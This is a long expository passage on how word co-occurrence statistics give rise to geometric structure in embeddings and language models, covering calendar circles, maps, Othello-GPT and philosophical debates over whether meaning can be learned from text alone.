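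The positions correlated with true longitude at 0.61 for the *Wall Street Journal* and about 0.3 for the other two papers. The correlations with latitude ranged from 0.32 to 0.44. Newspaper stories often open with a city and its state, which alone could have produced the result, so Louwerse and Zwaan repeated the analysis with raw counts of how often two cities appeared within a few words of each other in a trillion words of web text. They found correlations of 0.36 and 0.32.

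These maps are poor compared with the results from 28 students in Memphis, who placed the same cities from memory and whose average positions had correlations above 0.8. But comparing the newspaper maps directly with the probe results for Llama-2 would be unfair, because Gurnee and Tegmark's probe was trained on thousands of true coordinates, while the program that placed the cities used none and had no way to distinguish north from south. A fair baseline would fit the same kind of probe to vectors made from word counts.

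Even the rough maps show that ordinary text contains geographical information its writers did not set out to record. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) argues that a geographical map does not require any spatial computation. To judge that claim for language models, we need to know how co-occurrence counts could produce a circle or a map.

### Why equal intervals give waves

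In their 2026 paper on symmetry, Karkada and colleagues derive these shapes from the table M*, which records how far the co-occurrence of two words departs from chance. Their main assumption is that, for words on a common scale, this departure depends only on the interval between them, so January and March have the same entry as June and August. Wikipedia counts fit this assumption well for months and years.

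Suppose the words are evenly spaced around a cycle, and let C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on be the entries for words zero, one and two steps apart. Each row of the table is then the row above it, shifted by one place. To find the eigenvectors, try a wave that gives the word at position x the value cos(kx). Multiplying the table by this wave adds up shifted copies of it, and copies shifted equally in both directions combine into the original:

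cos(k(x + 1)) + cos(k(x − 1)) = 2 cos(k) cos(kx)

The result is the same wave multiplied by a constant, so the wave is an eigenvector. The constant is its eigenvalue:

λ(k) = C(0) + 2C(1) cos(k) + 2C(2) cos(2k) + …

If the cycle has an even number of words, the word directly opposite has no partner on the other side, so its term appears once instead of twice. The same argument works for a sine wave, with the same eigenvalue.

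In an invented example with the four seasons, each season's entry is 1 with itself, 0.4 with a neighbouring season and 0.1 with the opposite season.

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Spring | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Summer | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Autumn | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

A wave can fit zero, one or two whole cycles into the year, which makes k equal to 0°, 90° or 180°. The eigenvalues are

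- 1 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 1.9 for zero cycles
- 1 + 0 − 0.1 = 0.9 for one cycle, once for the cosine and once for the sine
- 1 − 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.3 for two cycles.

Multiplying each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the coordinates of the seasons, as it does for word2vec.

| Pattern | Eigenvalue | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.9 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
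| Cosine | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0 | −0.67 | 0 |
| Sine | 0.9 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | −0.67 |
| Alternating | 0.3 | 0.27 | −0.27 | 0.27 | −0.27 |

The constant pattern is the same for every season, so it disappears when we subtract the average. The equal pair forms a circle, with winter, spring, summer and autumn at quarter turns, each 0.67 from the centre. The alternating pattern moves winter and summer above the plane of the circle and spring and autumn below it, which is the simplest case of what researchers call a ripple. If each vector has only three numbers, the circle remains without the ripple.

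The circle also depends on neighbours occurring together more than opposites do. If we swap the two values, so that neighbours have 0.1 and opposites 0.4, the eigenvalues become 1.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 1.2. The main contrast is now the alternating pattern, which separates winter and summer from spring and autumn, and the circle comes after it. An explanation of the circle therefore needs both the symmetry and the fact that co-occurrence falls with distance.

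With twelve months, there are more waves. For counts that fall off exponentially, Karkada and colleagues find that the amplitude of the wave with n cycles per year is roughly proportional to 1/√(1 + (πσn)²), where σ measures how slowly the counts fall. The waves with the fewest cycles per year therefore have the largest amplitudes, and a plot of the two largest components shows a circle.

Years have a beginning and an end, so the waves don't have to return to their starting value. The slowest wave rises from low at one end of the range to high at the other, and the next is low at both ends and high in the middle. Plotting these two against each other gives an open arch, and faster waves add ripples. Karkada and colleagues find this shape for the years from 1700 to 2020 in both Wikipedia embeddings and Gemma 2 2B.

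The waves also explain why a probe can read out a date. A probe computes a weighted sum of components, and a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, such as the year itself, as closely as we like if it includes enough fast waves. With r components, the squared error falls roughly as 1/r for a timeline and as 1/√r for a two-dimensional map. Karkada and colleagues tested this by fitting probes to Wikipedia embeddings of 60 of the years since 1900 and predicting the rest. This test is close to the fair baseline that the newspaper study lacked, though for dates instead of cities.

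For geography, they built a table in which the entry for each pair of US states depends only on the distance between the states' centres. The table's leading patterns vary slowly across the country, and similar patterns appear in word embeddings and in Gemma 2 2B. They had to discard Gemma's largest component, which picked out states with two-token names, such as New York and West Virginia.

The proofs apply to word embeddings. For Gemma, the evidence is a resemblance between shapes, and a model that had learned the calendar in some other way might also arrange the months in a circle. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that such structure always comes from shared continuations. The paper describes small transformers trained on artificial languages in which contexts with different answers never shared a possible next token. In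 one language, an input containing "dark red" and "small circle" always led to the single label "red circle". Early in training, the activations grouped inputs by colour and by shape, but the grouping faded with enough training and capacity. A table of whole contexts and their next tokens can't explain the grouping, though a table of single words might, because "dark red" occurs in inputs for both "red circle" and "red square".

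### Deleting the counts between months

The circle of months does not require the counts of how often months occur together. Karkada and colleagues describe their test as removing all sentences in which two months occur together, but they actually edited the Wikipedia table. They set the count for every pair of months to its chance value, which made M* zero for those pairs, and left all other counts alone. They then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months, excluding "May" because of its other meaning, still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between them came close to the deleted values.

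The explanation is a hidden variable, the time of year, which affects how often many other words appear. "Ski", "December" and "January" are more common in text about winter, and "beach" is more common in text about summer. In another invented example, the year has two halves, winter and summer. "Ski" is 1.8 times as common as usual in winter text and 0.2 times as common in summer text, while "December" and "January" are each 1.5 and 0.5 times as common. If nothing else links the words, "ski" occurs with each month at (1.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) / 2 = 1.4 times the chance rate. "Beach" has the values for "ski" reversed, so its ratio with each month is 0.6. "December" and "January" therefore have similar rows in the table even if nobody writes them in the same sentence.

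Deleting the counts between months changes very little of the table, as did removing sentences containing both "king" and "queen". The twelve months have 144 entries among themselves, however many other seasonal words there are, but the eigenvalues of the seasonal patterns grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. With enough seasonal words, the leading eigenvectors barely change. Karkada and colleagues tested this on a table of only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words. The months still came out in order after the counts between them were deleted. When the table included the words "one" to "seventeen" instead of the seasonal words, the order did not return.

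The result limits what anyone can learn from the passages where a feature is active, because the counts that place "December" next to "January" may come mostly from passages that mention only one of them. However, the test used word embeddings, not a language model retrained on the reduced text.

### Taxonomies without a mechanism for taxonomy

Some concepts form a tree instead of a line or a cycle. Owls are a kind of bird, for example, and birds are a kind of animal. Nava and Wyart take such trees from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and find that words closer together in the tree have higher values in M* on average. They derive from this that the largest patterns separate the broadest branches and smaller ones make finer divisions.

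The numbers from the seasons example give a different result when the words form a tree. Suppose the words are "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish", and each has the value 1 with itself, 0.4 with the other word in its branch and 0.1 with each word in the other branch. The eigenvalues are 1.6 for the constant pattern, 1.2 for plants against animals, and 0.6 each for flower against tree and bird against fish. Because each word now has one near neighbour and two distant ones, the leading contrast is a split between the branches and there is no circle.

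Nava and Wyart tested the prediction on up to 5,000 sampled trees of 15 words for each starting word. The leading patterns matched the theory much better than with the words shuffled, both in word2vec-style embeddings and in Gemma 2B. For Gemma, they used the unembedding vectors, which turn the model's final activation into a score for each possible next token. Each token has one such vector, the same in every context, so these vectors are the part of a transformer that most resembles word2vec. The match gives little information about the layers between input and output.

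Kiho Park and colleagues had given a functional account of the same geometry in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. As Nava and Wyart describe it, a direction represents a concept because of how moving along it changes the model's output. Moving from "bird" towards "fish" should change which animal the model is likely to mention but not whether it mentions an animal. This suggests that the vector for "bird" should be the vector for "animal" plus a refinement at right angles to it, and in Gemma the angles are close to 90 degrees.

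Nava and Wyart computed the same angles for vectors built only from their fitted formula for co-occurrence. These were also close to right angles, while pairing each concept with the wrong parent gave clearly different results. They conclude that the geometry need not reflect a mechanism specific to hierarchy, and the test supports this, since the angles appear in vectors that have no mechanism. They also write that the organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". This stronger claim is about why Gemma's training produced the geometry, which a similarity between the two sets of vectors can't establish.

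Under Park and colleagues' account, moving an activation from "bird" towards "fish" while the model is running should leave the total probability of animal words about the same. Measuring angles alone doesn't test this prediction, and the prediction could be true even if the directions came from word counts.

### Calendar arithmetic

Researchers have intervened on the calendar circles. Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of the 49 weekday problems and 125 of the 144 month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but solved only 8 and 10, about what guessing would give, so a model can have the circles without being able to do this task.

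In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues fitted a circle to the activations at the day or month in the prompt. They then moved the point on the circle to the position of a different day or month and replaced everything else in the activation with its average over all prompts. If the model's answer depends on the day or month only through the circle, the answer should change to match the new one. In early layers, the intervention worked almost as well as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the new day or month, especially for weekdays.

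They measured the effect by the difference between the old and new answers' scores, called logits. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the new answer's logit was higher by 2.58 on average, which makes the new answer about 13 times as probable as the old one (e²·⁵⁸ ≈ 13). When they used the plane that the SAE had found, instead of one fitted to the calendar prompts, the difference was 2.01, which makes the new answer about 7 times as probable. Interventions stopped working around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies information about the day to the last token of the prompt.

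These models use the circle to identify the day, but they may not add by moving around it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding ordinary numbers. It adds 6 to 8, the number for August, to get 14, and later layers convert 14 into February.

Their main evidence comes from patching, which copies part of an activation from one run of the model into another. Copying the sum from "6+8=" into any month problem tended to make the model answer "February". Copying the sum from "six months after August" into an unrelated addition problem tended to make it answer 14. In more than 60% of such cases, the model produced the expected sum or that sum plus 100, and it never produced a month. When the model got the month problem wrong, the patch still revealed the correct sum in 63% of cases, such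 as 30 for twenty months after October. The errors on those problems often arose when the model turned the sum back into a month.

Most of the addition takes place in 28 neurons at layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons there. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, whereas setting all the other neurons in that layer to zero left it at 86%. The 28 neurons respond in cycles of 2, 5, 10 and larger round numbers, which suit decimal arithmetic, but not in cycles of 7 or 12. Feucht and colleagues found a circle for the answer only from about layer 22, after the sum was complete.

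The two sets of results are compatible if the circle at the word "August" encodes which month it is and later layers convert that into the number 8. But the circle alone doesn't show this, and it makes rotation look like the obvious method. Feucht and colleagues studied one model and only problems that count forwards, so other models may use a different method.

In Llama-2-7b, Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron whose activity rises with the release date of songs, films and books. When they held it at different values while the model completed sentences saying that a work "was written in 19", the predicted decade changed for all three works they show. This is evidence that the model uses the neuron for dates, but not that it uses the whole timeline a probe can recover.

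### What lies between Monday and Tuesday

If the seven days of the week lie on a circle, the arcs between them might represent times between one day and the next. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but found them small. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3° around the circle, compared with 44° to 60° between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

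They then tested whether the model uses the arcs. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", they moved the activation for the day halfway towards its neighbour, which changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it by the same amount in a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day mostly outside the circle.

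Uncertainty about the day doesn't put activations on the arcs between days either. Sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" moved the activation towards the centre of the circle, not around it. When Gupta and colleagues steered the activation around the circle at an early layer, the output changed little near each day and quickly between days, as we would expect from seven separate states. They caution that they can't yet say how reliably regions where the output changes little mark the activations a model normally uses.

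This fits the derivation from word counts, which gives positions for the seven words but does not cover points that no word occupies. "The model represents the week as a circle" describes the arrangement of the seven activations well, but the evidence does not show that the model tracks a continuous quantity.

### Statistics that carry facts

For months and cities, correlations in text overlap with knowledge of the world, though Gurnee and Tegmark present the two as alternative hypotheses. "Ski" occurs near "December" because people ski in winter, and newspapers mention Memphis with Nashville partly because the cities are close. A model that learned only these correlations would still have learned something true about seasons and places. Calling the geometry a product of statistics explains its origin, but not whether it is accurate or whether the model uses it. The calendar interventions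 show whether a few models use the circle, and that result doesn't depend on where the circle came from.

The text is still a distorted record of the world. In Wikipedia embeddings, the line of years has kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss those years. Louwerse and Zwaan found that how often a newspaper mentions a city correlates strongly with the city's population, at 0.85 for the *Wall Street Journal*. But the *Los Angeles Times* sample mentions Washington 2,404 times and Los Angeles 948 times, although Los Angeles had almost six times as many people. The students in Memphis also overestimated Washington's population, which was 0.6 million, guessing 2.4 million on average.

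Cases like these are the most useful for telling whether a model's map follows the world or the writing about it, because the two disagree. If a probe greatly overestimated Washington's population, that would suggest the model had learned how much people write about the city. If the probe got the population right, the number of mentions alone would be a weaker explanation, though other counts could still contain the correct figure.

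## Meaning from text alone: the octopus argument and Othello-GPT

The counts that place "Memphis" near "Nashville" relate words to other words. They do not obviously relate "Memphis" to a city in Tennessee. Labels for features depend on a relation to the world, because a reader who sees the label "deception" takes the feature to concern deceiving people, and not just the words that tend to appear near "deceive". Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that no system can learn this relation from text alone. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.)

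### Form, meaning and the octopus

Bender and Koller define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page or the bytes of a text file. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, and write it as a set M of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that people can use e to evoke. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. When someone says "Open the window!", for example, the intent is about a real window.

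Another relation, C, pairs each expression with its conventional meaning, the part of its meaning that stays the same across contexts. Bender and Koller adopt no particular theory of conventional meanings and require only that they have interpretations, such as a way to test a sentence for truth against a model of the world. C therefore also connects language to something outside it.

In the octopus thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English at first but is very good at statistics, and over time it learns to predict B's replies. O then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, O replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did to similar messages. A finds the reply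 meaningful, but only because A interprets it. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O cannot help because it has never connected "bear" or "stick" with anything in the world.

The bear example also requires inventiveness, so Bender and Koller add narrower cases. In one, a language model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without ever seeing a program's inputs or outputs, and is then asked to run a program. They take the meaning of a program to be the function from its inputs to its outputs. In the other, a model trains on English text and, separately, on photographs without captions, and must then say how many dogs in a photograph are jumping. They call these tests ridiculous to make the point that the training data lack what the tests require.

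In 2019, Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear message, and it generated "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give usable advice, and they often predict correctly what a short program will print. This improvement doesn't settle what a system could learn from text alone, for two reasons. Web text contains plenty of advice about bears, unlike the messages between A and B, and developers now also train many models on images, people's feedback and the results of running code.

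### The premises

The argument has three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain only expressions.
3. Expressions alone do not carry enough information to determine that relation.

If all three are true, training on text alone cannot teach a model meaning.

The premise about training data is true by definition, because Bender and Koller use "language model" only for systems that learn by predicting strings. They exempt systems that also learn from photographs or from records of whether a conversation succeeded. But it is less clear that text contains only form. Code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state what a function should return for a given input. Bender and Koller concede that a learner could work out the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to identify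 and interpret them. The developer may not need to, since any system that predicts code well must predict what follows "assert square(3) ==", whether or not it was built to recognize tests.

They defend the premise about information by arguing that people constantly have new things to say, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This assumes that a learner without meaning can only memorise. A learner might instead find a compact procedure that produces the right replies, even to new messages.

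### What a learner can get from assertions

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) formalised the dispute about unit tests in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. Their learner can query whether any two expressions have the same value in any given context. No corpus provides that much information, so the setting favours the learner. The learner must use the answers to build a representation of each expression. A separate procedure, which cannot make queries, then receives two representations and a context and decides whether the expressions have the same value in that context.

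The learner succeeds if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in arithmetic, where 2+6 is always 8. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, checks whether each one equals the target expression, and stops at the first that does. The search always ends because it eventually reaches the target itself. Two expressions with the same value stop the search at the same string, so that string's position can represent their value. The position shows only which expressions are equal, not what their value is.

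The learner can fail if an expression's value depends on context. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of small languages that differ only in a hidden number M, which may be infinite. For each number n, every language has one program that prints whether n is less than M and another that prints "True". Suppose the learner asks about n = 1, n = 5 and n = 100, and the two programs print the same thing each time. M could still be infinite or 101, and the programs would match at n = 200 only if it were infinite. Any finite list of questions leaves the same uncertainty at some larger n, so no procedure works for the whole family.

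This proof relies on strict conditions. The learner has to ask all its questions before it sees which n matters, n can be any size, and a single error counts as failure. If n has an upper limit, the learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range, which takes few questions even when the limit is large. Merrill and colleagues don't prove anything about natural language, but they expect it to be harder because what "the dog" refers to can depend on the situation as well as on the surrounding words. They show that assertions don't always suffice, but a model could still learn most of a language from them.

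### Entailment from the probabilities of sentences

People seldom state equalities explicitly, but what they write depends on what they believe. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) uses this dependence to recover entailment. A sentence x entails a sentence y if y is true in every situation where x is true.

They begin with a speaker who picks at random among the sentences the speaker believes. For such a speaker, x entails y exactly when the text "x y" has the same probability as the text "x x". Suppose, as an invented example, that John has zero, one, two or three cats, each with probability 1/4. At each step, the speaker either stops or says whichever of "at least one", "at least two" and "at least three" are true, choosing one option at random. The speaker has three options at each step if John has two cats, and four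 if he has three. The probability of saying "at least two" twice is therefore ¼ × (1/9 + 1/16) ≈ 0.043.

| First sentence | Probability of repeating it | Second sentence | Probability of the pair | Entailed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least two | 0.043 | At least one | 0.043 | Yes |
| At least two | 0.043 | At least three | 0.016 | No |
| At least one | 0.106 | At least two | 0.043 | No |

A learner who had only these probabilities could work out which sentence entails which, but not that the sentences are about cats. If the speaker were counting John's dogs instead, every number in the table would be the same. The example therefore counts against the premise about information only for relations between sentences, and not for the link between the word "coconut" and the object, which O would need to find one.

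The main theorem replaces the random speaker with one who follows the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation. This speaker prefers sentences that tell the listener more and avoids those that cost more effort, so the probability of a text is proportional to exp(α × information − cost), where α sets how much information matters. If $ marks the end of a text, then x entails y exactly when

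p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

The left side compares adding y after x with stopping after x. The right side makes the same comparison when the speaker has already said y. The two sides are equal when saying x makes y as redundant as saying y does. According to an erratum, the equation can also wrongly hold for rare sentences that nearly contradict each other.

If x and y have four words each, estimating these probabilities by counting would take about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the amount of text that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. If they have ten words each, it would take ten million times as much. A language model can extrapolate beyond the counts, but the equation includes the probability of saying y twice in a row. Such repetition is so rare in real text that estimating its probability well would do little to reduce a model's training loss.

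### The effect runs the other way

Two years later, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2. Their score was the logarithm of the equation's left side minus the logarithm of its right side. Under the theory, the score should be near zero when x entails y and higher when it does not. They compared the scores with people's judgements of thousands of sentence pairs.

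On all four general benchmarks, the score separated entailed pairs from the others better than chance and better than sentence length did, but entailed sentences had higher scores, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The separation was clearer for models that predicted text better, and in one model it grew sharply after about a billion tokens of training. On pairs designed to test "and" and "or", the score went in the predicted direction.

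The likely reason is that people repeat themselves more than Grice's ideal speaker would. In books, news, reviews and other web text, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed from the five sentences before them, whereas the theory allows a few in 100,000. Of the cases Merrill and colleagues examined, 44% repeated an earlier statement and 36% gave a summary or a conclusion. They tried assuming that writers repeat things in case the reader misses them, but this could not explain the reversal. A model of speakers who explain before they conclude might, but Merrill and colleagues have not worked out why "and" and "or" would differ.

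So the models' probabilities carry information about entailment, but not for the reason given in the theorem. The researchers also needed people's judgements, which a learner with only text would not have had, to find out which direction to use. Shared wording might also explain the result, because an entailed sentence often reuses words from the one before it, which would make it more probable whatever it means. Comparing sentence lengths doesn't rule this out. Bender and Koller cite a 2019 study by Tom McCoy and colleagues in which an earlier model, BERT, relied on such overlap in one of the same benchmarks.

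### Roles, communities and histories

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a concept gets its meaning mostly from its relations to other concepts, a view called conceptual role theory. Reference is an optional part of that role, so they reject the premise that meaning is a relation to something outside language. "Justice" refers to no object, and "perpetual motion machine" could not refer to one, yet both are meaningful. The concept of a postage stamp is related to those of payment, letter and delivery, and we would still recognise stamps made of glass, or stamps that existed only online, as something people pay for so that a letter is delivered.

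They add that text contains evidence of these relations because people's concepts produced it, much as the moon's movements contain evidence of gravity. Whether a model has learned the relations depends on how its internal states relate to one another, which nobody can determine from its training data or architecture. Research on features therefore matters more to conceptual role theory than to the other replies.

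The best objection is that different things can have the same roles, as with John's cats and dogs. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in rivers and taps looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have drawn the same inferences about "water" while talking about different liquids. The 2023 paper *Meaning and understanding in large language models* raises the related point that even theories based on inference need some link to perception and action, such as someone pointing and saying "this is a cat".

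Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, use Putnam's example in another defense of language models. They accept that words need a link to the world to refer, but deny that the speaker must have experienced what the words refer to. Suppose Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel. His word refers to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in sand would refer to nobody. The words in a model's training text also have histories that link them to the world, so the model's words may refer too, provided the model counts as a member of the community. Mandelkern and Linzen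 think it plausible that it does but don't prove it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) object in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a word's history often leaves its meaning open. "A bat is stuck in the window" could be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, since English speakers have used "bat" for both. The speaker's intention determines which one is meant. Someone who repeats the sentence without knowing which bat it was about can rely on the original speaker's intention, but a model that composes a new sentence has no such speaker. If the model also lacks intentions of its own, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue, nothing determines what the new sentence means. The objection depends on that premise, which Piantadosi and Hill dispute.

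In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that an internal state can be about something in the world if it carries information about that thing and if a process of selection, such as training, gave it the function of doing so. They think the case is strongest for models tuned with human feedback, because people judge those models' answers by standards that concern the world, such as truth. They hold that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient. However, it is hard to say what training selected for. Raters reward answers that seem true to them, so a state might have acquired the function of tracking what raters approve of, which differs from what is true whenever raters are wrong.

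### A game learned from lists of moves

Othello-GPT makes part of this dispute testable. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on the board game Othello, in which two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The model trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, each recorded as a list of squares, and learned to predict the next square. It never received the rules, a picture of the board or the colour of any disc.

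In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) tested the model on 1,000 random games and found that its top prediction was a legal move in 99.94% of positions. Memorising whole games can't explain this, because long random games almost never repeat. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) presents two possible explanations. The model may exploit superficial statistics of the move lists, or it may keep track of the board.

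Li and colleagues looked for a representation of the board using probes that predicted whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which use only weighted sums, were right for 76% to 79% of squares, while probes that were small neural networks reached 88% to 98%. But a neural network probe can do a good deal of computing, so, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the probe might have worked out the board instead of the model. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and linear probes became almost perfect. These labels suit the task because the same rule then applies to both players.

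Garg supplied the baseline these results needed. It records which player placed a disc on each square and how long ago, but never changes a disc's colour. A perfect score is possible because the moves fully determine the board.

| Labels | Probe | Baseline accuracy | Probe accuracy | Share of the remaining gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 0.80 | 0.74 | None |
| Black, white, empty | Neural network | 0.80 | 0.89 | 45% |
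| Mine, theirs, empty | Linear | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |

A probe accuracy of 0.74 is above the 0.46 expected from guessing, but it doesn't show that the model represents the board, because recording who played on each square would be more accurate. Only the probes that beat this baseline show that the activations reflect discs changing colour.

### Changing the board inside the model

As with the calendar circles, showing that the model uses the board requires an intervention. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) also makes this point.

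Suppose that three neighbouring squares hold one of the player's own discs, an opponent's disc and nothing. The empty square is a legal move, because a disc there would trap the opponent's disc. If the middle disc belonged to the player, the move would be illegal, unless it trapped discs in another direction. Researchers can make this change in the activations while leaving the list of moves alone. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes the method, which adds a multiple of the probe's direction for the new state of the square to the activation at each of the eight layers:

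h → h + γw

Here h is the activation, w is the direction and γ sets the size of the change. When Li and colleagues used their own method to edit the model's internal representation of the board, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board rather than on the board the input moves had produced. A table of which moves usually follow which would not predict this, because the input moves had not changed.

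The edits work best when made at several layers at once, though *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) notes that editing a single layer also has some effect. The paper's explanation is that the model builds its representation of the board gradually and uses it while still building it.

### Many local rules

In 2024, Jennifer Lin and colleagues argued that Othello-GPT had learned to compute the board with "a bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules. According to *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), Lin's team found a neuron that, after a move traps discs, becomes active and changes the colour of those discs in the model's representation of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes neurons using decision trees that predict their activity from the state of particular squares. A typical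 description is a list of alternatives, such as "this square is empty, the next is theirs and the one after is mine, or …". Neurons that follow the rule about trapping discs are concentrated in layers 5 and 6.

The local rules take the state of the board as their input, so these findings don't refute the claim that the model represents the board. Such rules can also cover every legal move on this board, even though they are called "heuristics". A move is legal if the square is empty and a line of opposing discs runs from it to one of the player's own. Counting every direction and every length of line, there are only 960 such patterns for the 60 squares that are empty at the start. A model with a neuron or two for each pattern would follow the rule completely, but it would have no general idea of trapping a line that it could apply to a larger board. Legal play therefore can't show whether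 a model has one general rule or hundreds of narrow ones, and researchers have to look at the neurons to find out.

What Othello-GPT learns also depends on its training games. Cao and colleagues report that Keyon Vafa and colleagues studied a version trained on real championship games. That model treated the same board differently depending on the moves that led to it, and it produced mostly invalid games after the researchers replaced a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. The version trained on random games did not have this problem. Good players choose a narrow range of moves, so a model can predict championship play well from familiar sequences, but it can't predict random play this way.

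Othello-GPT is strong evidence against the idea that a learner given only form must memorise. The move lists don't include disc colours, yet the model recovered and used them. It is weaker evidence about reference, because the board follows from the moves by the rules of the game, so nothing in it lies outside form in the way that a coconut lies outside the messages between A and B. The same move lists could describe wooden discs or lights on a panel, and the model would be the same. Piantadosi and Hill would count the recovered structure as part of meaning, while Bender and Koller could call it more form.

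### What the label "deception" would need

When a describer labels a feature "deception", the word has its ordinary meaning because the describer is using English, but the label doesn't give the feature that meaning. A reader who assumes it does is, like A, supplying an interpretation and crediting it to the source.

Cao and colleagues trained probes on Othello-GPT that distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and also distinguish three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, trapping nothing and moving out of turn. Someone who saw only the moves on which the "illegal" direction is active might wrongly label it "cheating". Cheating involves an intention to gain an unfair advantage, and a random game with an illegal move in it involves no such intention. Cao and colleagues use the more modest label "illegal" and leave it to later work to test whether the direction affects the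 model's play.

A feature called "deception" might activate on crime novels, reports of fraud and arguments about lying politicians. As with "court" and law, these passages leave it unclear whether the feature responds to a word or to a subject. The further evidence needed to show that the feature concerns deception depends on which theory of meaning one accepts.

- **Bender and Koller** hold that internal representations are neither conventional meanings nor intents, so no pattern among activations would satisfy them. They would want training data that record what speakers intended, and a test that depends on facts outside the text. "The shop is closed" is a lie only if the speaker believes that the shop is open.
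- **The work on entailment** suggests a weaker test that needs only text. "He told her the bridge was safe, knowing that it was not" implies an attempt to deceive without using any word for it, and "He denied that he had ever lied" uses such a word without implying that he had. The feature should be active on the former and not on the latter.
- **Piantadosi and Hill** would look at how the feature interacts with others. Features for "she knows it is false" and "she says it is true" should together activate it, and raising it should make the model less likely to continue as if the speaker were sincere.
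- **Mandelkern and Linzen** would look at the history of the word. That could make the word "deception" in a model's output refer to deception, but it doesn't help the feature, since no community uses a direction in activation space as a word. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) goes further and treats internal computation as the wrong place to look for reference.
- **Mollo and Millière** would need evidence from training that the feature carried information about real deception and that training preserved it for that reason. Comparing versions of the model before and after feedback that penalised deceptive answers would be a start.

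Hattiangadi and Schoubye would probably accept none of this without evidence that the model has intentions.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark trained probes to separate true statements from false ones. Garg found that a baseline using only the wording reached 97% to 99% accuracy on statements comparing two numbers, so the probes' success on those statements shows little. But probes trained only on number comparisons were also 97% accurate at judging whether Spanish words were translated correctly, while the baseline fell to 49%, about chance. The probes must therefore respond to something the two sets of statements share beyond their wording. This could be truth or agreement with what people usually write, and a test to separate the two would need statements that most people get wrong.

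## Neurons and features described from the text that activates them

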